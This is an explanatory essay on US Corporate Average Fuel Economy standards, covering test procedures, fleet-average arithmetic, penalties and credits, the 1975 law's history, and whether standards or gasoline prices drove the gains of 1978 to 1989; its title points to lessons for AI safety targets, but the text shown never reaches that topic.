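# US fuel-economy standards, 1975 to 2026: what they forced, what fuel prices did, and what follows for AI safety targets

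## How a fleet average is calculated, set and enforced

US Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards set a minimum for the average miles per gallon (mpg) of the new vehicles each carmaker produces in a year. Congress created them in *Public Law 94-163* (1975), after the Arab oil embargo, with a target of 27.5 mpg for passenger cars by 1985. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, sets and enforces the standards. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) oversees the testing and calculates each carmaker's average. Both agencies work in model years, which are production years that usually begin some months before the calendar year of the same number.

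Congress defined a CAFE standard as a "performance standard", which means that the law sets a result and each firm chooses how to reach it. New cars averaged 13.6 mpg in 1974 and 27.0 in 1985, according to DieselNet's *USA*, a technical guide to US vehicle rules, so the industry reached the result almost on schedule. CAFE is therefore an attractive precedent for people who want binding safety targets for artificial intelligence before there is a proven way to meet them. Whether it is a good precedent depends on how much of the gain came from the law, and how much from gasoline prices or from buyers who would have chosen thriftier cars anyway. To judge that, readers need to know what the mpg figure measures and what happens to a carmaker that misses the standard.

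### What the laboratory measures

A CAFE test takes place indoors, on rollers. The car follows a schedule that specifies its speed at every moment, according to EPA's *Detailed Test Information*. The city schedule imitates low-speed, stop-and-go traffic, and the highway schedule imitates free-flowing roads. The laboratory measures the carbon in the exhaust to calculate how much fuel the car burned. Carmakers supply most of the data, and EPA runs some of the tests at its own laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan.

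A car's combined fuel economy assumes that 55 percent of its miles are driven in the city and 45 percent on the highway, and it equals total miles divided by total gallons. *Why CAFE Worked*, David Greene's defense of the standards from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gives the example of the 1996 Ford Taurus, whose window sticker listed 20 mpg in the city and 29 on the highway. Over 100 miles, the 55 city miles take 2.75 gallons and the 45 highway miles about 1.55. The total is about 4.3 gallons, which gives 23.25 mpg, compared with 24.5 from a simple average of 20 and 29.

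Congress required compliance tests for cars to use the procedures of model year 1975, or others that give comparable results. Figures from 1985 and last year can therefore be compared directly, but they overstate average mileage on the road. Greene puts the average shortfall at about 15 percent, and says it varies by 10 percentage points or more in either direction with driving style and conditions. At the average shortfall, a car that scores 27.5 mpg in the laboratory gets about 23 mpg on the road.

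The gap has grown since. DieselNet puts laboratory results at 20 to 30 percent above real driving. When NHTSA announced a standard of 50.4 mpg for 2031, Consumer Reports, in *NHTSA Checks the Box on Its Legal Requirement to Set CAFE Standards*, equated it to roughly 38 mpg in real use, a shortfall of about a quarter. Consumer Reports (2013) attributed the gap to denser traffic and longer idling, and said many cars were covering 62 percent of their miles in the city. The shift toward city driving cannot be the main cause, because using 62 percent in the Taurus calculation lowers the result only from 23.25 to about 22.7 mpg. Most of the gap must come from conditions within each kind of trip, such as higher speeds, air conditioning, cold engines and time at red lights.

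EPA corrected for this on the window sticker, first by taking 15 percent off the combined result and then, from model year 2008, by adding tests for high speed, air conditioning and cold weather. The CAFE standards, and the figures that decide whether a carmaker has met them, are still in uncorrected laboratory mpg.

### From one car to a fleet

The same logic of adding gallons first governs the average for a whole fleet. The law prescribes a sales-weighted harmonic mean (strictly, it counts cars produced). If a carmaker builds n₁ cars of a model that gets f₁ mpg, n₂ cars of a model that gets f₂, and so on, then

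fleet average = (n₁ + n₂ + …) ÷ (n₁/f₁ + n₂/f₂ + …)

Suppose a firm builds 100,000 cars at 20 mpg and 100,000 at 40 mpg. To find the fleet average, divide the number of cars in each group by its mpg, which gives 5,000 and 2,500, then divide the total of 200,000 cars by the sum, 7,500. The result is 26.7 mpg. This matches the fuel the cars use over equal distances. If one car of each kind is driven 10,000 miles, they burn 500 and 250 gallons, and 20,000 miles on 750 gallons is 26.7 mpg. The ordinary average, 30 mpg, understates that fuel use.

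Because the fleet average is a harmonic mean, a given mpg gain raises it more when made on a less efficient car. If our firm improves its 20-mpg model by 5 mpg, the fleet average rises to 30.8 mpg. The same gain on the 40-mpg model raises it only to 27.7. Even if the firm replaced every 40-mpg car with one that used no fuel, the fleet would average only 40 mpg.

The formula also allows a firm to comply without any engineering, by changing its sales mix. If the standard is 27.5 mpg, our firm can meet it by building about 109,100 of the 40-mpg cars and 90,900 of the 20-mpg cars. It only has to persuade about 9,100 customers to take the smaller car, perhaps with a discount.

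### What a shortfall costs

A firm whose fleet average falls below the standard owes a fine. The 1975 rate was $5 for each tenth of a mile per gallon below the standard, multiplied by every car in the fleet, including those that individually beat the standard. A firm averaging 26.7 mpg against a standard of 27.5 is eight tenths short, so it owes $40 a car, or $8 million on 200,000 cars.

Forty dollars adds little to the price of a car. At the original rate, a carmaker could miss the standard by a full mile per gallon and pay $50 per car. A firm that thought only about money would improve its fleet as long as that cost less than $50 per mpg per car, and then pay the fine for any remaining shortfall. But Congress described missing a standard as unlawful conduct, and it let the government reduce the fine only in narrow cases: to prevent a bankruptcy, after a strike, a fire or an act of God,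 or where the Federal Trade Commission certified that competition would suffer. So some firms may have treated the standard as a law they had to obey, while others may have treated the fine as an expense they could choose to pay. DieselNet notes that the Clean Air Act, under which EPA later regulated carbon dioxide from cars, did not let carmakers pay a fine instead of complying. The CAFE rate rose in later decades but is now $0.00 in the U.S. Code's *Civil penalties* section.

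Carmakers can use credits from good years to offset bad ones. Under the 1975 law, a carmaker that beat its standard earned a credit at the same $5 rate, which it could set against a fine from the year before or, if there was none, the year after. Congress later loosened the rule. Under the U.S. Code's *Automobile Fuel Economy* (2011) chapter, a firm earns one credit per car for each tenth of a mile per gallon above the standard, and it may use the credits for any of the three model years before or the five after. Our firm is short by eight tenths on 200,000 cars, or 1.6 million credits. If its next 200,000 cars average 28.3 miles per gallon, it earns enough credits to cover the shortfall. It may also submit a plan to earn the credits within three years, which NHTSA must approve unless it thinks the firm is unlikely to deliver. The 2007 amendments also directed NHTSA to let firms move credits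 between their own fleets, within limits, and allowed it to let firms sell credits to one another. Because credits can cover a shortfall, one missed standard is weak evidence that a carmaker failed, and compliance in a given year is weak evidence that its cars were good enough that year.

### Which vehicles count together

A carmaker can have more than one average. Congress had EPA split each firm's passenger cars into a domestic fleet, where at least 75 percent of the cost came from value added in the United States or Canada, and an imported fleet, and treat the two as if separate companies had made them. Suppose our firm's 40-mpg cars come from abroad. Its domestic fleet now averages 20 mpg, which is 7.5 short of the standard, and the original fine on those 100,000 cars is $37.5 million instead of $8 million. The imports are far above the standard, but under the 1975 rules they cannot offset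 the domestic shortfall.

Light trucks, the legal class that takes in pickups, vans and most sport-utility vehicles, have separate standards, and lower ones. Suppose the 20-mpg vehicle in our example counts as a light truck. The car fleet then averages 40 and passes with ease, while the truck faces an easier number. The vehicles on the road are the same in every version of the story. (Since the reforms of the 2000s a vehicle's target has also depended on its footprint, the area between its four wheels.)

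### How NHTSA chooses the number

Congress wrote some of the early standards into the statute. For the rest it gave NHTSA a test, which survives in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*: each standard must be the "maximum feasible" average that carmakers can achieve in that model year. In deciding what that is, the agency has to consider

- technological feasibility;
- economic practicability;
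- the effect of other federal vehicle standards on fuel economy;
- the need of the United States to conserve energy.

NHTSA must consider other federal vehicle standards because a rule on crash safety or exhaust, for example, may add weight or reduce engine efficiency. The need to conserve energy favors a higher standard, while economic practicability tends to favor a lower one. The statute doesn't assign weights to the four factors, so the officials in charge have a lot of discretion. In 2022 NHTSA required a fleet average of roughly 49 mpg for model year 2026. A later proposal, which NHTSA describes in *Corporate Average Fuel Economy*, would bring the fleet to about 34.5 mpg in 2031. NHTSA presented both as the maximum feasible.

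When NHTSA sets a standard, it must also ignore credits and vehicles that run only on alternative fuels, such as electric cars. Carmakers may use both to comply, so a standard can be easier to meet than the analysis behind it implies.

Regulators must announce a stricter standard at least 18 months before the model year begins. That is enough time for carmakers to adjust prices and production but short for designing a new engine, so regulators have to announce a standard meant to change engineering much earlier.

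### Mpg, technology and the frontier

When people say that fuel economy improved, they may mean the mpg of the cars firms sold, the technology in those cars, or what engineers could have built. These three fail to improve together more often than one might expect.

Mpg is the test result for the car as sold. Efficiency technology is any change that gets more miles from a gallon at the same weight and power, such as a gearbox with more speeds. The technical frontier is the best mpg attainable in a given year for a car of a given weight, power and cost. A car can be well below the frontier because its maker has not used technology that is already available.

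According to a calculation Greene reports, a typical 1975 car, which weighed 4,000 pounds and got 15 mpg, would have got 25 mpg if built with mid-1990s technology. A carmaker could have used all of that improvement to raise mpg, or used it to carry a bigger engine and a heavier body until the car was back at 15 mpg. In the second case, twenty years of better engineering would not have shown up in the mpg figures. In practice, firms have often divided the improvement between fuel economy and larger, more powerful cars. EPA finds that fuel economy, horsepower and weight have all generally risen together since 2004.

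So average mpg can stay flat while technology improves, or rise without any improvement, as it did when our firm sold more small cars. EPA (2026) attributes the overall trend to both the mix of vehicles and their technology. The mix now includes battery-electric cars and plug-in hybrids, without which the 2024 on-road average would have been 1.7 mpg lower.

### Binding and technology-forcing standards

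A standard is binding if it makes a firm do something it would not have done at current prices and demand. Compliance alone doesn't show this. If gasoline is expensive enough that a carmaker would sell a 30-mpg fleet anyway, it meets a 27.5-mpg standard without changing anything. If the fine for missing the standard is low, a carmaker may improve its fleet only until further improvement would cost more than paying the fine.

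A standard is technology-forcing if it requires a result that existing commercial products do not yet deliver. A binding standard need not be technology-forcing. The firm that sold 9,100 extra small cars to reach 27.5 mpg was bound by its standard, but it met the standard with a model already on sale. A technology-forcing standard can also have no effect, if a jump in fuel prices would have brought the required cars to market on the same date.

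"Does not yet deliver" could mean two things. The missing product may need only parts that engineers understand but have not yet put into production, or it may need an invention. The maximum-feasible test strongly favors the first case, because an agency that must find a standard feasible will want to point to the technology that makes it so. Greene, who thinks the standards were a success, says they worked partly because officials took considerable care to make sure that cost-effective, marketable technology would be available to meet them. That care is also a reason to doubt that the standards forced anyone to invent much.

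Greene holds the standards largely responsible for the near doubling of car mpg between 1975 and 1984. The obvious alternative is that expensive fuel led buyers to want more efficient cars. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what carmakers would have built without a standard, which nobody observed. The years when fuel was expensive and the standards were rising cannot by themselves separate the two effects, since both encouraged higher mpg. Better evidence comes from the years when gasoline became cheap but the standards stayed in place, or when gasoline became expensive but the car standard had not changed for more than a decade.

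## 1973 to 1978: Congress requires 27.5 miles per gallon

Senators were working on fuel economy before the oil crisis. Ernest Hollings introduced a Motor Vehicle Fuel Economy Act in May 1973, and the Senate Commerce Committee held hearings on it in June. The subject became urgent in October, when Arab oil producers stopped shipments to the United States. By December, the Senate had voted to require carmakers to raise fuel economy at least 50 percent above that of 1974 models by 1984, as Time reported in *The Painful Change to Thinking Small*. The House did not pass a comparable bill, and the measure died.

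The main reason for trying again was oil imports. The Senate Committee on Commerce, in *Automobile Fuel Economy and Research and Development Act of 1975* (1975), put US consumption at more than 17 million barrels of oil a day, over a third of it from abroad. Cars burned about 6.5 million barrels a day, roughly as much as the country imported. President Gerald Ford wanted a voluntary program in which the industry would improve its average fuel economy by 40 percent by 1980, provided Congress froze emission standards for five years. The committee proposed mandatory increases of 50 percent by 1980 and 100 percent by 1985, which would raise the 1974 average of 14 mpg to 21 and then 28. Eighteen months earlier, the senators had sought a 50 percent gain over ten years.

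Congress put a version of this into the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, a large law that dealt mostly with oil prices and supplies. President Ford signed it on December 22, 1975.

### The schedule

The Act set the car standard at 18 mpg for model year 1978, 19 for 1979, 20 for 1980 and 27.5 for 1985, and left the standards for 1981 to 1984 to the Department of Transportation. NHTSA set them at 22, 24, 26 and 27, according to Kwoka (1980), in *Behavior of an Auto Firm Under the Fuel Economy Constraint*, a Federal Trade Commission working paper. Most of the increase came early. NHTSA required 26 mpg in 1983, when a straight line from 20 to 27.5 would have reached 24.5, and left only half a mile per gallon for the last year. Claybrook (2006), in *Testimony of Joan Claybrook*, recalls issuing the 27.5 standard as head of the agency in 1977, but Congress had already chosen that number, and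 the agency's real discretion was over the 1981 to 1984 standards.

New cars of model year 1975 averaged about 15.8 mpg on the official test, so the 27.5 mpg standard required a 74 percent increase in ten years. The Act did not cause the rise from 14 mpg the year before, because the 1975 cars were on sale before President Ford signed it. The committee linked that improvement to catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust after it leaves the engine and so let engineers tune the engine for economy. Kwoka puts the average at 17.6 mpg by 1977, the last year without a standard. Carmakers had by then known about the 1978 standard for more than a year, so the Act may have contributed to the later part of the rise.

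The early standards required little improvement. A year early, the industry was already within half a mile per gallon of the 1978 standard. The 1980 standard of 20 mpg was also close to the target in President Ford's voluntary program, which works out to 19.6. The two numbers aren't quite comparable, because Ford's was an industry average and the Act's was a minimum for each company, so any company above the minimum would pull the industry average above 20. The main difference was that Congress dropped the emissions freeze that the industry had asked for in return. The 1985 standard, however, went far beyond anything carmakers had offered.

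### Why an average and not a tax

Congress could have taxed gasoline or inefficient cars instead of setting standards. In February 1975 Hollings proposed a version of this, with penalties and rebates for people who bought new cars. The Senate Committee on Commerce preferred standards because its members wanted to know how much oil they would save. A tax would have set the price but left legislators guessing how buyers and carmakers would respond. They would know the mpg under a standard, if firms complied, though they would have to guess the cost. The Department of Transportation calculated that the proposed standards would save 780,000 barrels a day by 1980 and more than 2 million by 1985, about a third of imports at the time.

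The members also doubted that higher gasoline prices would raise fuel economy much. The department had estimated that a 24-cent rise in the price of gasoline by 1980 would add only 0.3 mpg to that year's new cars. The committee admitted that the data were "sketchy", but it based a good part of its case against a tax on them. If the estimate was about right, fuel prices can't explain much of the change in mpg after 1975, but if it was far too low, the standards deserve less credit than their supporters give them.

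Carmakers had a financial reason to resist market pressure to build smaller cars. The committee quoted a buyers' magazine's estimate that a manufacturer made $200 to $250 on a big car and $100 to $150 on a small one.

Because the standard applied to a company's average and not to each car, a company could keep selling big sedans if it sold enough fuel-efficient cars to offset them. Kwoka says Congress preferred the average to a "gas guzzler" tax because it preserved manufacturers' flexibility and a wide choice for buyers.

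Greene later made an economic argument for the same choice. He estimated that the difference to a 1990s buyer between a 30 mpg car and a 40 mpg car was only about $100, because the fuel savings roughly covered the cost of the extra technology. When buyers are nearly indifferent, carmakers have little reason to redesign, even if fuel is expensive, and a firm that redesigns its whole line alone takes an enormous risk. The risk is smaller if every firm has to redesign at once, because buyers can easily switch to a rival's car but are much less likely to give up on new cars altogether. Greene's figures come from a later market with cheaper gasoline, so they support the reasoning of 1975 but don't show that it was right at the time.

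Kwoka found that a fleet-average standard can increase total car sales, which offsets some of the fuel savings. A tax on inefficient cars would not have this weakness. He modeled a firm with a 15-mpg large car and a 25-mpg small one, over a period too short to re-engineer either. To reach 20 mpg, the firm has to sell five small cars for every three large ones, so it raises the price of the large car and cuts the price of the small one. The fleet average rises from 18.6 to 20 mpg, but total sales also rise, from 6,399 cars to 6,794, and the additional cars burn fuel. The fuel saved is only about 14 percent of what regulators would calculate if they assumed constant sales.

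Kwoka picked those numbers to illustrate a possibility, and he thought a standard was unlikely to raise total fuel use. His model also adds 10,000 miles of driving for every extra car sold, though many of the buyers would presumably have driven an older car instead. So the 14 percent figure is probably too pessimistic, but having to meet an average did give firms a reason to sell small cars cheaply, which a tax on large cars would not have done.

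Congress wrote no number into the law for light trucks. The committee proposed that the Secretary of Transportation set truck standards at the maximum feasible level, and it exempted trucks from the 50 and 100 percent goals. It gave no detailed reason, but it answered the worry that people with trailers would need big cars by pointing out that light trucks, which were outside the goals, could do much of the towing. The drafters were already treating trucks as a way to meet demand that the car standard might restrict, long before buyers moved to trucks in large numbers.

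### What engineers thought possible

Research on feasibility had also begun before the embargo. In the second half of 1973, researchers sponsored by the U.S. Department of Transportation and EPA compared possible engines, transmissions, tires, accessories, body shapes and weight savings with those of 1973 cars, then combined the most promising changes in three paper designs. *Improvement of Automobile Fuel Economy* (1974) reports a very similar study by engineers who had tested standard and intermediate 1973 cars on the road and in the laboratory. They considered only hardware that could be in production by model year 1980, allowed for future emission limits, and calculated gains of 30 to 70 percent for combinations of changes. The two projects are so close in date and method that they probably shouldn't count as independent evidence.

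The Senate committee relied most on a report that the Department of Transportation and EPA made to Congress on October 24, 1974. The report estimated that fuel economy could rise by up to 63 percent by 1980. To achieve this, carmakers would have to cut weight and air drag, improve transmissions, resize and tune engines to suit the lighter cars, and sell more small cars, until compacts and subcompacts made up 65 percent of sales. The Federal Energy Administration, the government's new energy agency, produced a separate estimate for the committee.

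In the comparison below, percentages are converted to mpg from the 1974 average of 14.

| Estimate or standard | Model year | Average mpg | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford's voluntary program | 1980 | 19.6 | Five-year freeze on emission standards |
| Federal Energy Administration | 1980 | Up to 21 | Same mix of large and small cars |
| Federal Energy Administration | 1980 | Up to 22 | Small-car output at existing maximum capacity |
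| Department of Transportation and EPA | 1980 | Up to 22.8 | Maximum technology, 65 percent small cars |
| Rand Corporation | 1985 | Possibly over 30 | Vigorous and successful research |
| The 1975 Act | 1980 | 20 | Minimum for each firm |
| The 1975 Act | 1985 | 27.5 | Minimum for each firm |

The Federal Energy Administration's two estimates differ only in the sales mix. Using all the existing capacity for small cars added 1 mpg, and making cars of each size more efficient added the other 7. By these estimates, the 1980 standard did not require Americans to switch to small cars.

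The studies' cost estimates were also optimistic. An economics panel working on the October 1974 report estimated that a 43 percent improvement in fuel economy would raise the price of a car by $242 to $296. Over ten years, savings on fuel and maintenance would still leave the owner ahead by $306 on a subcompact and $1,558 on a luxury car. The Senate Committee on Commerce used the panel's figures to estimate that a 50 percent gain would require about $325 million a year in investment, when the industry was spending around $2.5 billion a year on plant and equipment.

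There was reason to doubt that figure even then. General Motors, Ford and Chrysler had announced or expected to spend a total of $5.5 billion within about three years on lighter, more efficient cars. That total was more than five times the annual rate the committee had in mind. Congress's General Accounting Office later reported in *Producing More Fuel-Efficient Automobiles* that the domestic industry expected to spend over $70 billion in 1980 dollars. Part of the gap arises because some of that money would have gone into new models anyway and 27.5 mpg was a harder target than 21. Still, the early studies' predictions of what engineers could do seem to have been more accurate than their predictions of what it would cost.

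Nearly all of this evidence concerned 1980. For 1985 the committee relied on a written statement from Sorrel Wildhorn of the Rand Corporation, a research institute, who thought that more than 30 mpg might be possible if companies pursued new technology vigorously and the research succeeded. A fleet that achieved everything in the October 1974 report would have reached 22.8 mpg in 1980 and would have needed a further 21 percent improvement to reach 27.5. The committee had no list of parts that would provide this gain, and it called any standard for 1985 "somewhat speculative".

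The committee's bill also offered up to $175 million in research funding, and up to the same amount in loan guarantees, to develop prototypes of advanced cars. The committee reviewed eight alternatives to the ordinary gasoline engine, including diesels, gas turbines and batteries, and found serious problems with most of them. The members would have had less reason to look so widely if they had been certain that existing engines would be enough for 1985, though they also wanted cleaner exhaust.

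Greene cites four studies as evidence of the officials' care, but two of them, by the Energy Resources Council in 1976 and the Department of Transportation in 1977, came out after Ford had signed the Act. They were too late to help Congress choose 27.5, though they could help NHTSA choose the standards for 1981 to 1984. To set those four standards, the department had to develop an organization, methods for judging feasibility and a large body of engineering and financial data, according to the *Review of Department of Transportation regulatory procedure (average fuel economy standards program)*. So Congress chose the number for 1985 first, and the government did much of the detailed engineering analysis afterwards.

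### What the industry and its allies predicted

According to the committee, the carmakers said they could achieve a 40 percent improvement in fuel economy by 1980, but only with a five-year moratorium on new emission and safety standards. The committee didn't believe them, mainly because of their record. In April 1973 General Motors had told regulators that catalytic converters carried an "unreasonable risk of business catastrophe" and might stop production entirely. By November its president was urging Congress to keep emission standards strict enough to require them. In 1964 two carmakers had told California that they could not install emission devices before model year 1967, but when the state insisted, they installed them on the 1966 models.

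These episodes are a good reason to discount the industry's warnings, but they are weaker evidence on whether 28 mpg was possible. Converters already existed in 1973, and the argument was about how fast firms could mass-produce them. But nobody had yet designed a full range of American cars that would average 28 mpg.

Robert Griffin of Michigan and James Buckley of New York, who dissented from the committee's report, made the argument about small cars. About 20 percent of American families had five or more members, they wrote, and small cars were "just not adequate" for them. They quoted John Heywood, who directed the automotive laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and called it "clearly untrue" that manufacturers could dictate the weight of the cars people bought. If buyers refused the small cars, carmakers would have to cut production of large ones, at a time when 170,000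 auto workers were already unemployed. At the bill's highest rate, General Motors could owe $500 million for missing the standard by a single mile per gallon. (Congress settled on half that rate.)

The committee answered by estimating that somewhat fewer than a million buyers a year needed a big car for a large family or a trailer, and that even the most drastic shift in sales needed for 1980 would leave at least a million full-size and luxury cars on the market. Its answer for 1985 was weaker. It conceded that there could be "special problems" if carmakers insisted on staying with the ordinary gasoline engine, and suggested diesels for towing.

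Griffin and Buckley had a stronger argument about emissions. EPA's administrator, Russell Train, had acknowledged that California's stricter limits for 1977 might reduce the fuel economy of cars there by 8 to 24 percent with the technology then available. Leonard Woodcock, the president of the auto workers' union, supported fuel-economy standards but asked Congress to ease the emission rules. The committee relied instead on EPA's finding that fuel economy and emission control did not inherently conflict, and that the loss depended on which control technology a firm used. These claims can both be true, but a loss of 8 to 24 percent was as large as some of the gains that engineers were promising. Whether carmakers could reach 27.5 mpg therefore depended partly on what Congress would decide about exhaust, and on controls they had yet to adopt.

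### How far the target lay beyond proven methods

When the House debated its version of the bill, Clarence Brown of Ohio moved to delete the 28-mpg goal for 1985. He said nobody knew how to reach it, and wanted the Department of Transportation to set the number after more study. The House rejected his amendment, 284 to 117. The League of Conservation Voters, which was campaigning for the goal, replied in *Fuel Efficiency Standards* (1975) that the National Science Foundation had shown 28 mpg to be feasible "right now". That claim is hard to reconcile with the official estimates, which projected that carmakers would average under 23 mpg in 1980 even if they used every available technique. It might have been true of a fleet made up almost entirely of small cars, but the bill's supporters said they could avoid that outcome.

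Brown was right that nobody had shown how to get a normal range of American cars to 28 mpg, but he was wrong if he meant that engineers had no idea where to start. They had published a way to achieve more than half of the increase from 14 mpg with lighter bodies, smaller engines, better transmissions and less drag, none of which needed an invention. The target was well beyond the cars on sale but within what informed engineers thought possible. Congress was relying on work that nobody had yet laid out in detail only for the last 5 mpg or so. The law was technology-forcing mainly in that it required firms to put known methods into mass production.

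The embargo explains why a subject that had interested a few senators became law. *Why Auto Mileage Rules Should Be Relaxed* (Heritage Foundation, 1985) says Congress passed the Act in the "near-panic" that followed. But panic doesn't explain the details well, since Congress gave the industry ten years to reach 27.5 mpg and made the first few standards easy to meet.

The final Act also let the Department of Transportation change the standard, subject to a congressional veto, as Claybrook recounts. The Senate bill would have let the Secretary of Transportation revise the 1985 goal as late as 1982 unless either house objected. The committee still wrote that carmakers needed "a stable target to shoot for", and it did not want the 1982 review to lead to wholesale revision. A carmaker planning its 1985 models in the late 1970s had a firm number to design for, but it could also hope to persuade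 a later administration to lower it.

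## 1978 to 1989: how cars improved, and whether standards or fuel prices caused it

New cars averaged 27.0 mpg in 1985 and peaked at 28.6 mpg in 1988, according to *Savings from CAFE* (DeCicco 1992), a report from the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy that projects oil savings. The standard rose every year from 1978 to 1985. Gasoline prices rose sharply in 1979 and 1980, then fell for most of the decade. Knowing what engineers changed helps us judge whether the standard or fuel prices mattered more, because carmakers can make some changes within a year but need several years for others.

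### What changed in the cars

Cars became much lighter. The average domestic car weighed 4,380 pounds in 1975, 3,711 in 1979 and 3,310 in 1983, in the figures Greene uses. A lighter car needs less energy to accelerate and to keep its tires rolling, and it can have a smaller engine without becoming slower. If fuel use had fallen in full proportion to weight, the 1975 average of 15.8 mpg would have risen to about 21. This estimate is generous because air drag doesn't depend on weight, so at least half of the rise to 27 mpg must have come from something else.

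Carmakers cut weight more by shrinking large cars than by replacing them with very small ones. Between 1975 and 1991, cars over 4,000 pounds almost disappeared, but the number of cars weighing 2,250 pounds or less also fell.

*Unused power surge compromises U.S. road vehicles sustainability* (2026) dates a sharp drop in the power of new cars to 1975 and a drop in weight to 1978 and 1979, and attributes both to new EPA regulations after the oil shock. The fuel-economy standards can't explain the 1975 drop, because they became law only in the last days of that year. Expensive gasoline and the existing exhaust rules are more likely causes. It makes sense that power fell before weight, because a carmaker can fit a smaller engine fairly quickly, while a lighter body needs new tooling.

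Front-wheel drive was one way to make the body lighter. Most American cars of 1975 had the engine in front and drove the rear wheels through a long shaft under the floor. In a front-wheel-drive car, the engine and gearbox sit together at the front, usually sideways. The designer can then leave out the shaft and the heavy rear axle and shorten the hood, so the same seats fit into a smaller, lighter car.

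Fuel injection replaced the carburetor, which uses the suction of incoming air to draw in fuel. Carburetors fed the cylinders unevenly, so engineers set the mixture rich enough for the worst-supplied cylinder to fire, which wasted some fuel in the others. An injector sprays a measured amount of fuel, and an electronic controller can adjust that amount for temperature and load or shut off the fuel while the car coasts.

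Automatic transmissions wasted fuel in a different way. The engine drives the gearbox through a torque converter, in which one bladed wheel throws oil against another. The oil lets the car stand still with the engine running, but even at a steady 55 mph the gearbox-side wheel turns slightly slower than the engine-side wheel, and the lost energy heats the oil. A lock-up converter has a clutch that joins the two wheels when the car is cruising, so they turn at the same speed.

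Extra gears let the engine run more slowly on the highway. This saves fuel because friction rises with engine speed, and because a slower engine needs a wider throttle opening to produce the same power, so its pistons do less work pulling in air. At a road speed where an engine would turn at 3,000 revolutions a minute in direct drive, a fourth gear with a ratio of 0.7 reduces that to 2,100.

These technologies all existed before 1975. Citroën had sold front-wheel-drive cars in France since 1934, and Packard had offered a lock-up clutch in 1949. In the decade after 1975, such technologies spread to millions of ordinary American cars.

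Carmakers adopted fuel injection partly to control pollution. Greene lists multi-point fuel injection among the period's pollution controls, alongside the three-way catalytic converter. The converter needs a nearly exact ratio of air to fuel, which injectors maintain much better than a carburetor does. So some of the gain in mpg was probably a by-product of exhaust rules. A study that divides the whole gain between fuel-economy standards and gasoline prices will attribute this part to the wrong cause.

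Buyers seem to have gained about as much as they paid. Greene and J. T. Liu estimated in 1988 what the changes in cars' size, weight, performance and fuel economy between 1978 and 1985 were worth to buyers. The average benefit was slightly more than the average cost increase of about $500. If that is right, buyers had no strong reason either to demand the new cars or to refuse them.

### Engineering or a different sales mix

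Carmakers could also have raised their averages by selling more small cars. In 1995 Greene and Y. H. Fan separated the two routes with a method called Divisia decomposition. Let sᵢ be the share of new vehicles in size class i, and gᵢ the gallons those vehicles use per mile. The fleet's average fuel use is G = Σ sᵢgᵢ, and a small change in it is approximately

ΔG = Σ gᵢΔsᵢ + Σ sᵢΔgᵢ

The Δsᵢ sum measures the effect of buyers moving between classes, with fuel use within each class held constant. The Δgᵢ sum measures the effect of vehicles within each class using less fuel. Adding up the small changes over time gives the total for each effect.

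From 1975 to 1993, changes in the sales mix raised the combined average fuel economy of cars and light trucks by about half a mile per gallon. Shifts among car classes and among truck classes helped, but the move from cars to trucks offset part of the gain. The combined average rose from 15.3 mpg in 1975 to 24.6 in 1996, so the mix accounts for roughly a twentieth of the improvement.

The car classes behind this result depend on interior space, so if a sedan stays as roomy but loses 800 pounds and a third of its power, its whole gain in fuel economy counts as better design. That category is broader than efficiency technology alone, which the economist Christopher Knittel later estimated separately. The period also ends in 1993, when gasoline was cheap and many buyers had gone back to larger vehicles. Greene observes that the market share of small cars rose and fell with the price of gasoline,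 so the sales mix must have contributed more around 1980 than it did by 1993.

Still, the decomposition is good evidence that carmakers met the standards mainly by redesigning their cars rather than by moving Americans into smaller classes of car. It doesn't show why they redesigned them.

### The case for fuel prices

Robert Crandall, Howard Gruenspecht, Theodore Keeler and Lester Lave argued in *Regulating the Automobile* (1986), a Brookings Institution book, that gasoline prices caused the improvement in fuel economy. Greene, who disagrees, summarizes their reasoning. Cars take years to design, so a law signed at the end of 1975 could barely have affected the 1978 models, and its main effects could not have appeared before 1979 or 1980. The four then calculated how the industry would have responded to fuel prices alone and concluded that prices explained essentially all of the improvement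 from 1970 to 1983, which was "very close to what would have been expected without the CAFE standards."

The timing gives them some support. Domestic cars lost about 670 pounds by 1979 and only 400 more by 1983. Carmakers must have planned much of the early reduction soon after the embargo, when the law was new or not yet passed. But the Senate had already voted for a 50 percent improvement in fuel economy in December 1973, so carmakers who approved lighter cars in 1974 may have been responding to fuel prices, the prospect of regulation or both.

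The calculation about prices is harder to defend. It depends on the elasticity of mpg with respect to the price of fuel, which is the percentage rise in mpg that follows a 1 percent rise in price. A few early studies estimated it at about 0.5. Later studies, which had data from more price swings, estimated it at 0.2 or less. After inflation, the price of gasoline somewhat less than doubled between 1973 and its peak in 1981. Even if it had fully doubled, an elasticity of 0.5 would have raised the new-car average from 14.2 mpg in 1973 to 20.1, and an elasticity of 0.2 would have raised it to 16.3. For price alone to explain the 1985 average of 27.0 mpg, the elasticity would have to be about 0.9.

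Later estimates may understate how strongly carmakers responded to the oil shocks, because carmakers design for the prices they expect, and in 1980 many people expected oil to keep getting more expensive. But the response would have to be several times larger than those estimates imply for prices to explain all of the improvement in fuel economy.

Greene also says the critics contradict themselves. Crandall later argued, with John Graham, that the standards had made cars lighter and therefore more dangerous. But if the standards had no effect before 1983, then fuel prices caused the 1,000-pound drop in weight and any deaths that resulted from it. The objection is good, but it doesn't show which claim the critics should give up.

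J. W. Mayo and J. E. Mathis reached a similar conclusion to Crandall's in 1988. They regressed average fuel economy on the standard for 1978 to 1984, found no statistically significant effect, and inferred that the standards had not worked. But they had too little data to support this inference. Seven model years provide only seven values of the standard, each higher than the last, while fuel economy also rose, so a large effect can easily fail to reach statistical significance. Goldberg (1996), in *The Effects of the Corporate Average Fuel Efficiency Standards*, dismisses the result for a different and mistaken reason, that the standards were not mandatory in those years, when in fact the first took effect in 1978.

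The 1979 model year shows how quickly the main cause could shift between standards and fuel prices. Kwoka compared one big car and one small car from each firm and calculated how many small ones it had to sell per big one to meet the 19 mpg standard. General Motors needed about one Chevette for every two Impalas. Ford's small car, the Pinto, got only 22 mpg, so Ford needed almost two Pintos for every LTD. Publicity about fires in the Pinto's gas tank was also hurting its sales. In April the government projected that Ford would average 18.9 mpg, just short of the standard, although Ford had been raising the prices of its big cars and rationing their larger engines.

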